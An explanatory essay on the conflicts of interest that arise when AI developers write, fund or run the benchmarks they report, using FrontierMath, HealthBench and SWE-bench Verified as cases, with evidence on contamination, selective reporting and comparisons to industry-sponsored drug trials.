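# Conflicts of interest when AI developers author or fund the benchmarks they report

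## How AI benchmarks are made, scored and reported, and who makes them

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing AI models. Developers, the companies that train and sell these models, publish benchmark scores with most of their releases, and researchers, customers, journalists and regulators treat the scores as evidence of what a model can do. Some developers also write benchmarks, or pay others to write them, and then report how their own models scored. This gives them a conflict of interest, and people in the field disagree about how much harm it does.

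OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has both funded and written benchmarks. It funded FrontierMath, a set of several hundred very hard mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI built. In 2025 it wrote and released BrowseComp and HealthBench. BrowseComp tests whether a model can find obscure facts on the web, and HealthBench scores a model's replies in health conversations against criteria that physicians wrote.

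*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI benchmark as a combination of test datasets and metrics that represents a task or ability, and that a community of researchers typically chooses as a shared basis for comparison. A test dataset pairs each input with the desired output and must be separate from the model's training data. The metric turns the model's outputs into a number.

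Benchmark scores can affect research, funding and regulation. In 1987 the first speech recognition benchmark from DARPA, the US defence research agency, showed AI systems doing no better than plain statistical methods, and the result helped to dry up funding for years, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). In 2012 a neural network's win on ImageNet, an image recognition benchmark, set off the deep learning boom. The EU's AI Act now relies on benchmarks to help decide which general-purpose models carry systemic risk, as Eriksson and colleagues point out.

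### Following one score

*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, divides benchmark evaluation into three stages: choosing an objective and a test, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. FrontierMath is a convenient example of these stages.

Expert mathematicians write and vet the problems in FrontierMath. Each problem must have an answer that a computer can check, often a whole number. A typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch of mathematics several hours to solve, and the hardest take days. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the set has 338 problems, including 43 in a top tier of exceptional difficulty, and all but 12 are private. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed another 12 after finding errors in 42% of the set.

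The model then works on each problem inside a scaffold, the software that supplies its tools, instructions and computing budget. FrontierMath's scaffold lets the model run Python code and use up to 1,000,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of input and output combined. The scaffold forces the model to answer once it reaches 660,000 tokens. The model submits its answer as a short Python function, which a program runs for at most 30 seconds. The score is the share of problems the model answers correctly, with missing answers counted as wrong.

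Other benchmarks are graded differently. GPQA Diamond consists of 198 multiple-choice science questions, and a program searches the model's reply for the letter it chose. Epoch AI gives no credit for a reply in the wrong format, which is why a few weak models scored 13 to 15%, below the 25% expected from blind guessing. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks, software tests determine whether the model's code works. When many different answers could be good, as with medical advice, the grader is often a second AI model and uses a rubric, a list of criteria that each carry points. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the governments in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators to check AI graders against human judgements on a representative sample.

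Each of these steps leaves room for choice, and Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* gives an idea of how much the choices matter. The effect is small on GPQA Diamond, where different prompts and settings moved one OpenAI model's score between 74% and 80%, a range within the noise for a test of that size. It is larger on tasks that a model carries out over many steps. On SWE-bench Verified, changing only the scaffold made a difference of up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model. The developer MiniMax reports a gap of 23 percentage points on another test, tau-bench, depending on which programming interface connects its model to the scaffold. The list of questions can also change, as when OpenAI ran its models o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 problems because of infrastructure trouble.

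Two careful evaluators can get different scores for the same model on the same benchmark. This makes it harder to interpret self-reported scores, which developers measure and publish for their own models. In October 2024 Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI measured an average of 55% over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributed the gap to differences in settings but could not trace it further, because evaluators often don't report their prompts and sampling settings.

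A gap that large seems unusual, at least on this benchmark. Epoch AI also took the best model it had tested from each of eight developers and compared its own GPQA Diamond results with the published ones. For GPT-5, Epoch AI's result was 84.5% and the published score was 85.7%. None of the eight differences was statistically significant, but with standard errors of 2 to 3 points, a developer's score could be some 4 to 6 points too high without the difference being significant. Seven of the eight published scores came from the developers themselves (Mistral's came from a third party), and six of those seven were higher than Epoch AI's. The average excess was only about one point, so any bias here is slight. The comparison doesn't test whether a benchmark suits one developer's models in the first place.

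### Contamination and held-out sets

Contamination is the presence of benchmark questions or answers in a model's training data. It raises the model's score without raising the ability it is meant to measure. This can happen unintentionally, because developers train on enormous amounts of text from the internet, where many benchmarks are available. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt remarks in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* that statisticians prescribe locking test data in a vault, but machine learning researchers did the opposite.

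Training on a benchmark's exact questions is the severe form of the problem, but governments in the International Network warn that training on its format can also raise a score above what the model would get on unfamiliar material. A developer can also gain from having the questions without training on them, because its engineers can adjust prompts and settings until the score on those questions goes up. The network therefore advises evaluators to tune on one part of the questions and report results only on another, and lists failing to do so among the most common and consequential mistakes.

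Benchmark makers usually guard against contamination by keeping problems private. Epoch AI keeps most of FrontierMath unpublished, and NIST (2026) has started a programme in which developers volunteer their models for testing on data the agency keeps private. But a company that paid for a private benchmark may still have access to it. A held-out set gives stronger protection because it consists of problems whose solutions, and sometimes whose statements, a particular developer does not have. If the developer's model does about as well on these problems as on the ones the developer could see, contamination probably does not explain the score. This comparison only works if the two groups of problems are equally hard.

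### Conflicts of interest and the developer's roles

A conflict of interest exists when someone who should judge impartially stands to gain from one result. Fraud requires deliberate deception, such as inventing a score, or training a model on the answers and denying it, whereas a conflict comes with a person's position and can exist while everyone behaves honestly. For example, *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) discloses that Bohacek used to work for Google DeepMind, one of the developers whose habits the paper studies. Nothing suggests that this biased the analysis, and readers who know about it can take it into account.

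With benchmarks the conflict can enter at several points, because a developer can hold any of six roles:

- As author, it decides which abilities the benchmark covers, which questions go in and what counts as a right answer.
- As funder, it pays another body to do that work. The money may bring privileges with it. OpenAI, for instance, has exclusive access to part of FrontierMath.
- As owner of the questions, it decides who else may see them, and therefore who can check a score.
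- As supplier of the grader, it provides the AI model that marks the answers, as OpenAI did for HealthBench.
- As runner of the test, it picks the scaffold, the prompt, the computing budget and the number of attempts.
- As selector, it decides which of the finished results the public gets to read.

Almost every developer tests its own models and chooses which results to publish. Fewer write or fund the benchmarks they report. It helps to distinguish all six roles, because a remedy for a conflict in one may not address a conflict in another. An outside laboratory that reruns a benchmark checks how the test was run but does not change which questions the author chose. Private questions guard against contamination, but a developer can still leave a poor result out of its announcement.

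### What developers highlighted in 2025

Selection is the easiest of these roles to observe from outside because launch announcements are public. Baack and colleagues reviewed the announcements of 139 model releases in 2025 from 11 developers, seven of them American or European and four Chinese. They recorded all 231 benchmarks mentioned and looked up the affiliations of the people who wrote them.

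Of those authors, 43.9% worked in industry and 39.0% at universities, with most of the rest at non-profit organisations. The industry share was higher among newer benchmarks, and much higher among the new ones that Western developers chose.

| Benchmarks highlighted by | Industry authors, all benchmarks | Industry authors, benchmarks from 2025 | Academic authors, all benchmarks | Academic authors, benchmarks from 2025 |
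|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 11 developers | 43.9% | 49.3% | 39.0% | 33.0% |
| Western developers | 52.3% | 64.5% | 38.2% | 27.9% |
| Chinese developers | 42.6% | 46.2% | 42.8% | 45.4% |

*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of benchmark articles from leading AI conferences, classed 230 articles as purely academic, 186 as a mix of academia and industry, and 33 as purely industrial. These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, which count people rather than articles, but the benchmarks in launch announcements seem to lean further towards industry than the field as a whole.

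The 43.9% and 64.5% figures include industry authors who don't work for the developer whose model is being tested, so neither is the share of benchmarks that developers wrote for themselves. A Google researcher's benchmark in an Anthropic announcement counts as industry work, and so does one from a company that trains no models. Counting authors also gives large teams more weight, so a paper with fifty authors counts ten times as much as a paper with five.

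Baack and colleagues found that 36 of the 231 benchmarks, about 16%, were fully or partly created by a developer that then used them on one of its own models. OpenAI alone highlighted ten of its own benchmarks.

They also found that 63.2% of the benchmarks (146) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and that 38.5% were reported for only one model. A customer who compares two rival announcements will therefore often find no common test, or only a few very popular ones such as AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems. Even if all 36 of the developer-made benchmarks were among the 146, at least 110 of the 146 were made by somebody else, so the finding doesn't show that developers mostly test their models on benchmarks they made themselves.

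The trend over time is harder to judge, because Baack and colleagues' data cover announcements from only one year. They conclude that developers increasingly highlight benchmarks they created themselves, and 52.8% of the 36 date from 2025, compared with 28.1% of all benchmarks in the dataset. But a developer can feature its own benchmark on the day it comes out, while an academic one may take months to become widely used, so industry benchmarks would probably be overrepresented among the newest ones in any year. Data on announcements from 2023 and 2024 would help to separate a real shift from this effect.

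The study also leaves out model cards, the longer technical documents in which developers often report further tests. Its figures therefore describe what developers chose to advertise, which may be much narrower than what they measured.

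## The case against developers writing or funding their own tests

Critics of developer-made benchmarks point out that making and scoring a benchmark takes many decisions with no single right answer. A developer stands to gain from some of the possible choices, so its decisions may favour its own models. Critics don't usually accuse anyone of fraud.

*Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) compares benchmarks with university entrance and bar exams. AI evaluation has no invigilators, identity checks or appeals, and the field often accepts practices such as unlimited attempts. Wohnig and colleagues have an interest of their own, because they propose an alternative testing platform, PeerBench, that might one day charge developers.

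In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) make a more political argument. They describe a closed cycle in which the same people decide how to evaluate AI, build the systems, and profit when others adopt them. They accept that most researchers probably mean well, and that widespread intentional misconduct would be hard or impossible to prove. They argue that much of the harm comes from ordinary decisions that are each defensible, and that powerful companies bear more of the responsibility because they could change the system.

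Eriksson and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre wrote the broadest survey of the criticism, reviewing about 110 studies from 2014 to 2024. They conclude that commercial and competitive pressures fundamentally shape benchmarking. The review covered only work that was mainly about the flaws of benchmarks, so the number of studies doesn't show how widely researchers agree.

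### What a good score is worth

Buyers can't easily measure how capable a model is, so they rely partly on published scores. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) treats capability as a credence good, a product whose quality buyers have trouble judging even after using it, such as car repairs. In the paper's simulation, scores influence which models customers adopt, and adoption brings in revenue and attracts funders. The simulated funders, which include venture capitalists, companies, government agencies and foundations, also look at the scores directly when deciding what to fund. The simulation shows how the incentive could work but doesn't measure how much revenue an extra point brings.

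The research that Eriksson and colleagues reviewed describes benchmarks as part of corporate marketing, used to attract customers and investors and to show that a company is ahead of its rivals. Developers' spending is more concrete evidence that they expect to benefit from high scores. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing power to get a high score on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that OpenAI didn't write.

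Scores also affect which models businesses and public bodies choose to deploy, and Branford and Kraft argue that these users have no real means of auditing them. Esposito, Zhang and Ansari argue in *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) that the incentive to shape a benchmark's design grows with the stakes. Esposito is chief economist at micro1, which supplies human experts to AI developers and so also has a stake in how evaluation develops.

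Developers don't seem to expect buyers to ignore a benchmark once its flaws come out, though doing so might limit the reward for a slanted one. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that peer-reviewed evidence contradicted the answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Baack and colleagues found that more than 60% of the benchmark's mentions in 2025 launch announcements came after that report. The criticism evidently didn't put developers off, though the figure doesn't mean that the benchmark became more popular, since nearly half the year was left when the report came out.

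### Choosing the questions

Benchmark authors probably have the most freedom in choosing the questions. Suppose model A gets 80% on search tasks and 50% on synthesis tasks, which require it to combine several sources into one answer. Model B gets 50% on search and 80% on synthesis. If search counts for 70% of the marks, A scores 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 50 = 71%, and B scores 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 80 = 59%. If synthesis counts for 70% instead, B scores 71% and A scores 59%.

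| Share of marks for search | Share of marks for synthesis | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 71% | 59% |
| 50% | 50% | 65% | 65% |
| 30% | 70% | 59% | 71% |

Every number in the table is true, but the author chose the winner by setting the weights of the two skills. If *w* is the share of marks for search, A leads by 30 × (2*w* − 1) points, so moving ten percentage points of weight from one skill to the other changes A's lead by six points.

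Many benchmarks give every question the same value, so the weight of each kind of question depends on how many there are, even if nobody set it deliberately. A team that has spent a year improving a model's search skills may find search questions easier to think of and sincerely believe they matter more, and so write more of them.

If A is better than B at both skills, no choice of weights can put B ahead, although the weights can change the size of A's lead. The author has the most influence when the leading models are close overall but good at different things.

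Selecting individual questions can change scores much more than weighting whole skills. Wohnig and colleagues imagine two models, A and B, that each solve half of the tasks in some field. A would score 100% and B 0% on a test containing only the tasks that A solves and B fails.

Filtering questions by trying them on existing models is a milder problem. According to Wohnig and colleagues, Humanity's Last Exam kept only questions that five chosen models all got wrong, which penalises those five and gives any newer model an artificial advantage. A developer that filters questions with its own current model would handicap that model against its rivals, but would also make its next model look like a bigger improvement than it is.

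A benchmark can also cover a much narrower mix of subjects than advertised. Baack and colleagues found that the five most popular benchmarks of general knowledge and reasoning all lean heavily towards science and technology. In Humanity's Last Exam, 41% of the questions are mathematics and 9% cover the humanities and social sciences. Its makers, the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, had no leading model to promote, so a lopsided mix can arise without that motive. A developer writing its own benchmark is just as free to choose the subjects, and has a reason to choose those that suit its model.

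### From the format to the announcement

A company that writes a benchmark knows the format first and can train its model on similar tasks. Its rivals may not see the format until the company publishes its own model's score. A benchmark paper at a leading AI conference usually takes five to six months from submission to publication, though many appear earlier as preprints.

Branford and Kraft mention a common suspicion that developers choose training examples that closely resemble the tasks in SWE-bench, the parent of SWE-bench Verified, with effects similar to memorisation. Any developer could do this because SWE-bench is public, but a developer with its own benchmark can start before other companies.

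Seeing the actual questions can help much more. Eriksson and colleagues describe a 2023 test in which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave GPT-4 easy problems from Codeforces, a website for programming contests. The model regularly solved problems added before 5 September 2021 but none of the later ones, which suggests that it had memorised the older answers. GPT-4 is weak by current standards, and a stronger model would solve some of the new problems, but it could still benefit from having seen the old ones.

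Even if a developer keeps the questions out of training, its staff can read the model's wrong answers, work out which skills are missing and train those skills with other material. The model may really improve, but it will improve first in the skills that the benchmark tests. Outsiders often can't tell how much of the test data a model has seen. Eriksson and colleagues cite a count from October 2024 in which developers had reported the overlap between training and test data for only 9 of 30 models.

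A developer that writes its own test also decides who marks the answers and what earns credit. A rubric that awards points for every relevant fact, for example, will tend to favour models that write long answers, and a developer whose models do this may find the rubric natural. An AI grader from the same developer may give higher marks to answers that resemble its own.

A grader can influence research well beyond one test. RealToxicityPrompts, a benchmark for hateful and offensive output, uses an automatic scorer, Perspective API, to classify text as toxic. Branford and Kraft observe that researchers came to accept this scorer as the standard despite its biases and other limitations.

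Epoch AI found that the scaffold used to run a test can by itself change a score considerably. A developer usually knows much better how to get good results from its own model than from a rival's, so running the rival's model with default settings may be enough to put it at a disadvantage, even if the developer isn't trying to sabotage it.

Meta's Llama 4, released in 2025, is a more troubling case. Branford and Kraft quote Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who said in an interview that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks. Earlier, in April 2025, TechCrunch reported that a Meta executive denied artificially boosting the scores. If LeCun's account is right, Meta did more than make an honest choice of settings, because no single one of those models could give a customer the best score on every test. But this case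 concerns how a developer ran tests, so it isn't evidence about who should write them.

Poor documentation makes such choices hard to spot. Eriksson and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis of 24 leading language model benchmarks. Only four came with scripts for replicating the results, and no more than ten included repeated evaluations or reported statistical significance.

Developers also choose which results to publish. If two models are equally good and each of 20 benchmarks favours one or the other at random, each model will win about ten. A developer that publishes only its wins will seem to be ahead everywhere, even though every score is accurate. A developer can get a similar advantage by submitting many variants of a model to a leaderboard and publishing only the best result.

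Owning the benchmark makes selective publication harder to detect. If a developer leaves a well-known outside test out of its announcement, readers may notice, and somebody else can run the test. But if it quietly shelves its own benchmark because its model did badly, nobody outside the company knows the benchmark existed, so critics can't say how often this happens.

A developer can also change what a published score seems to mean. The LiveCodeBench paper describes the benchmark as a test of programming, but Baack and colleagues found that only 53.7% of launch announcements presented it as related to coding. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai have used it as evidence of reasoning, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence".

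### Influence over what researchers work on

Some of the critics' objections would remain even if every score were fair. Branford and Kraft argue that whoever defines a popular benchmark also influences what other researchers work on. Researchers at universities and small laboratories compete to improve the score, while large companies are best placed to turn the improvements into products. Branford and Kraft call this exploitation, in the political philosopher Iris Marion Young's sense, because the benefits of many people's work go mainly to a few institutions.

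They give language as an example. Most popular benchmarks for language models test only English, so researchers who work on less widely represented languages get little recognition. Safety is another gap, at least in what developers advertise. None of the benchmarks in Baack and colleagues' data tested for social bias or resistance to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the text a model reads. Developers usually put such results in model cards instead.

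Large companies also have an advantage on benchmarks that others write, because many benchmarks reward the large amounts of data and computing power these companies have. Industry's share of the biggest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021, according to research cited in a review by Eriksson and colleagues. But the same review notes that researchers at a handful of elite institutions introduced the dominant benchmark datasets. Taking benchmarks away from developers could therefore move influence over benchmarks to another small group.

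### The comparison with drug trials

These arguments show how a developer's interest could affect a score, but not by how much. Some critics have compared technology companies' funding of research with the tobacco industry's, and Wohnig and colleagues mention the credit rating agency Moody's as a source of credible oversight. Moody's is an awkward model because the companies whose debt it rates generally pay for the ratings. Drug trials are a closer comparison because pharmaceutical companies often pay for tests of their own products, and researchers have studied the results for decades.

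The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) covered 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report that the treatment worked well (risk ratio 1.27, 95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37) and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (risk ratio 1.34, 95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.51).

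The sponsored studies were at least as carefully designed by the usual standards, and they did better on blinding, which means keeping people in a trial from knowing who receives which treatment. So the difference probably came from choices that standard quality checks don't catch, such as which rival drug to compare against and at what dose. Part of the difference may be innocent, because a company has good reason to pay for trials of drugs it expects to work.

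Trials that compare two companies' drugs directly are even more like a benchmark. *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres et al., 2006) collected 42 reports of such trials for newer antipsychotic drugs, 33 of them sponsored by a drug company. In 90% of the sponsored trials, the overall outcome favoured the sponsor's drug. The three drugs in the title can't each be better overall than the next in a circle, so sponsors' choices must have influenced at least some of the results. The possible sources of bias the paper identified included doses, patient selection, statistical methods and the wording of the findings. Most of these have a fairly close counterpart in benchmarking, where a developer can choose the settings, the questions and the results to highlight.

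The drug-trial percentages don't carry over to AI, however, because benchmarks differ from drug trials in ways that could make bias either less or more of a problem. A drug trial can take years and needs patients, while an outside laboratory can often rerun a public benchmark within days, so a misleading score should be easier to expose unless the developer keeps the questions private. But drug companies usually have to register a trial publicly and name its main outcome, whereas an AI developer can decide what counts as success after seeing how its model performs. The developer can also train the model for the kind of question it knows the benchmark will contain, which has no equivalent in a drug trial.

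## The case for developers writing or funding tests

Developer-made benchmarks are defended mainly by developers and by evaluators they fund, such as Epoch AI. These defenders have a stake in the debate, as do some critics. They don't usually deny the conflict of interest, but they argue that hard tests are expensive, that developers know things outsiders don't, and that a company harms its own research if it spoils a test it relies on. They add that anyone can check a test once the developer has released it.

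### What a hard test costs

A few years ago it was easy to write questions that AI models failed. Now the questions often have to come from specialists, who expect payment or credit.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), the paper that introduced that benchmark, gives unusually full figures on what it took to build. The organisers offered co-authorship to anyone whose question they accepted, and $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. They logged over 70,000 attempts, of which about 13,000 produced a question that the models used as a filter failed to answer correctly. After expert review, the public set came to 2,500 questions, fewer than 4 for every 100 attempts. At least 1,950 of these earned no prize money, so even with this budget the benchmark relied on a lot of unpaid expert work.

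Fees for FrontierMath problems seem to have risen as models improved. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter in the flying buttress thread cited Epoch AI job advertisements offering $300 to $1,000 per problem, and roughly guessed that the whole project cost $400,000 to $2 million. For the top tier, mathematicians could earn $7,500 per problem that OpenAI's o4-mini failed to solve, according to Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI*. Thirty of them spent a weekend in Berkeley, California, on the last batch and found ten such problems. Epoch AI (2026) delivered 50 problems in that tier. At $7,500 each, they would cost $375,000, not counting staff, travel or review.

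Checking the questions costs money too. When OpenAI made SWE-bench Verified in 2024, three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems, about 5,100 reviews for a 500-problem benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later audit in which at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve. The engineers still found serious flaws in 59.4% of those problems.

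In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch AI defended its deal with OpenAI partly on the grounds that evaluations of FrontierMath's quality and scale take substantial resources. It said it had approached several potential funders before partnering with OpenAI, but didn't name the others or say why they hadn't paid.

Developers can afford to fund benchmarks. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, suggests in *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* measuring benchmark budgets as a percentage of AI companies' revenue. A $2 million benchmark would be 0.02% of $10 billion, and the companies' combined revenue in 2025 was tens of billions of dollars. Burnham's colleague Tom Adamczewski expects benchmark costs to keep rising but thinks the benefits may keep pace, because knowing what AI can do matters more as it becomes more powerful.

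Some researchers have found cheaper methods, at least in mathematics. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 50 models on 162 problems, taken from new mathematics competitions as soon as they came out, for about $2,000 in usage fees. *EternalMath* (2026) generates problems automatically from theorems and has people audit the results instead of writing the questions. But the best models in *MathArena* already averaged about 91% on four competitions with short final answers. Competitions that ask for proofs were harder, but every solution needed two human graders. It's also unclear how either method would work in a subject such as medicine, where no program can verify that advice is good.

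Benchmark makers can also get money from philanthropies. Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI $4.1 million in general support in April 2024 and $22.7 million in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*. Schmidt Sciences paid for the pilot of a newer FrontierMath benchmark of unsolved problems. If the LessWrong estimate is about right, the original FrontierMath would have used a tenth to a half of the 2024 grant, so Epoch AI had reason to look for a sponsor. The cost argument convincingly shows that somebody has to pay experts. It doesn't show that a developer must pay them, and still less that whoever pays should own the questions.

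### What developers know

Lambert (2026) observes in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that raising scores is expensive, but that the field has a much clearer idea of how to do it than of how to create meaningful benchmarks for the strongest models. Developers work with those models every day, can see what users ask and where the answers go wrong, and can test a model months before anyone else has it.

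OpenAI said it wrote HealthBench because many existing health evaluations were unrealistic, lacked rigorous checks against physicians' opinions, or left the best models no room to improve, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. Some outside experts agreed. Ethan Goh, who directs an AI evaluation group at Stanford, said models were scoring close to 100% on older tests built from doctors' exams. Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, called HealthBench highly complementary to Stanford's own benchmark, MedHELM, because it covers situations outside health systems.

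HealthBench is weaker evidence for the knowledge argument than it first appears. OpenAI produced the 5,000 conversations partly with AI and partly by having people try to trip models up, rather than taking them from its users' chats. It worked with 262 physicians on the marking criteria. Knowledge of real use may have guided the choice of topics, but a university with enough money could have done much the same.

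The SWE-bench Verified audit is a better example. OpenAI ran its o3 model on the benchmark 64 times to identify the problems it kept failing, then paid engineers to determine whether the model or the test was at fault. OpenAI also noticed that a later model, GPT-5.2, solved 31 tasks that should have been almost impossible. One task's tests required a parameter that the task never mentioned, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from the software's release notes. An outsider who saw only the final score would have attributed that solution to coding skill.

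Developers also need test results before release to decide whether a model is safe to deploy. Outside testers can help at that stage only if the developer gives them access, and the terms may be restrictive. In 2025 Epoch AI was considering pre-release testing but worried that nondisclosure agreements would keep it from sharing what it learned.

This is a good reason for developers to run tests and to advise the people who write them. It is a weaker reason for developers to write the tests themselves, since an outside author can give a developer a finished test to run on an unreleased model.

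### Would a developer spoil its own test?

Developers have a selfish reason to keep their tests clean, because they rely on the results to guide their own research. If a model has already seen the answers to a mathematics test, its score won't show whether a new training method has made it better at mathematics, and the developer may spend a lot of money scaling up a method that doesn't work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* argues that flawed tests can distort the company's research priorities and safety decisions.

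In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, its own benchmark, and urged other developers to do the same. It published evidence that its own model and models from Anthropic and Google could reproduce some of the benchmark's solutions from memory. But OpenAI gave up fairly little, because the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months and the benchmark was becoming less useful for both marketing and research. The contamination also came from public code that many developers train on, so the episode is weak evidence about whether a company would resist using answers it had been given privately.

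The larger problem is that the incentive argument covers only a company's internal use of tests. Researchers need an accurate score, but the people who write the launch announcement would like a high one. A company with two tests of the same skill can keep one uncontaminated for its researchers and publish the score from the other.

Even honest use of a test can inflate a published score. Suppose a company tries ten equally good versions of a model on a 100-question test, and each version has a true success rate of 50%. The standard error of each score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the best of the ten scores will on average be about 1.5 standard errors too high, so the winning version will score about 58% even though nobody trained on the questions. The researchers can correct for this by running the winner on new questions, but even if the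 incentive argument is right, the company could still advertise the 58%.

Critics of the FrontierMath arrangement were concerned about indirect uses of the test material as well as direct training on it. Gary Marcus, a well-known sceptic of AI companies' claims, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI should disclose how far it had trained "directly or indirectly" on the material it had access to. A developer's interest in clean tests is a fairly good reason to doubt that it would knowingly train on the answers, but it is much less reassuring about indirect uses.

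### Checking a public test

When a developer releases its questions, marking criteria and code, outsiders don't have to trust its account of the results. A rival can run its own models with better settings. An academic can reweight the topics to see whether the ranking changes, or use a different grader. Justin Norden, chief executive of the healthcare company Qualified Health, welcomed HealthBench for this reason, and Shah said Stanford would include the data in its work.

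When a benchmark's tasks are public, outsiders can check them for flaws without the owner's permission, as OpenAI did with SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI had recommended this coding benchmark from the data company Scale AI as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, and then audited its 731 public tasks. An automated check flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken, and five engineers reviewed each of those. They judged 249 broken, about 34% of the benchmark. In a separate review, AI agents supervised by humans judged 27% broken. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

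But the audit took at least 1,430 individual reviews by engineers, and few critics of AI companies can afford that. Rerunning a test can be expensive even when the questions are free. On PaperBench, an OpenAI benchmark in which AI agents try to replicate research papers, one evaluation costs about $9,500, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). OpenAI made a cheaper version because many groups couldn't afford the full one. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, an academic project, spent about $40,000 to run nine models once each on nine benchmarks. Repeating every run eight times to get reliable results would have cost about $320,000.

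Checks become cheaper over time. The cost of reaching a given level of performance falls between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, according to Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*. But a check that becomes affordable a year after launch comes too late for the customers and investors who relied on the original score.

Releasing a test also exposes it to contamination, as happened with SWE-bench Verified. Humanity's Last Exam tried to avoid this by publishing 2,500 questions and keeping others private. The openness argument does not support FrontierMath, because Epoch AI needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems OpenAI commissioned.

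### Taking the money but keeping control

A middle position is that developers may pay for tests if the funding is public and somebody else keeps control of the tests. Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025), by its director Jaime Sevilla, is probably the clearest statement of this position from an organisation that has accepted such funding. Sevilla describes FrontierMath as a gamble that succeeded, because it became a popular measure of AI capabilities, and says that paid projects subsidise Epoch AI's public research. But Sevilla concedes that OpenAI's exclusive access "has diminished confidence in FrontierMath results for OpenAI models". For future benchmarks, Epoch AI promised to keep ownership, offer AI companies equitable access and name its funders.

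Under an arrangement like this, the developer would only fund the test. It would not own the questions, have better access to them than its rivals, or decide which results are published. That would address most of the critics' objections to FrontierMath, although an evaluator that hopes for another contract would still have a reason to please its client.

It's less clear that developers would pay on these terms. Since 2025 Google DeepMind and xAI have paid Epoch AI to evaluate their models, and OpenAI has paid for an audit of FrontierMath's data and for work on checking answers to the unsolved problems. These services are useful, but none is a new benchmark. Epoch AI lists no benchmark that a developer has commissioned since Epoch AI made its promise.

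### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about facts that somebody could measure.

One issue is whether access to a test raises a developer's scores. Held-out questions can help settle this if rival models answer them too, because a similar drop in all the models' scores would suggest that the held-out questions are just harder.

Another question is whether developers' benchmarks favour their own models by design. A developer that wins on its own benchmark may just have the best model. It would be more suspicious if its models regularly ranked higher on its own benchmarks than on other people's tests of the same skill.

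People also disagree about whether an AI grader favours models from its own company. Researchers can test this by having human experts or another company's model mark the same answers. The issue also affects benchmarks that developers didn't write. Humanity's Last Exam, for example, used OpenAI's o3-mini to judge answers. A grader has little discretion when marking that benchmark's short, definite answers, but much more when marking a long reply to a patient.

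If every organisation capable of writing a hard test depends on developers for money or access, banning developers from writing their own tests may only hide the conflict of interest. But if independent testers exist and can raise enough money, the argument from cost is much weaker.

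## What OpenAI paid for and could see in FrontierMath, and when this was disclosed

FrontierMath is probably the best-known case of a developer paying for a benchmark and then advertising its own score on it. Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024 but didn't publish the main terms of its deal with OpenAI until late January 2025. By then OpenAI had cited its FrontierMath score when presenting a new model, o3. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was paying for them.

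### From the first paper to the clarification

The paper that introduced FrontierMath came out in early November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians had contributed new, unpublished problems. The paper did not disclose that OpenAI had supported the work. Epoch AI's agreement with OpenAI required it to get permission before publicly disclosing the company's involvement. Epoch AI had asked for permission before the announcement, but OpenAI gave it only around the time it presented o3, on 20 December.

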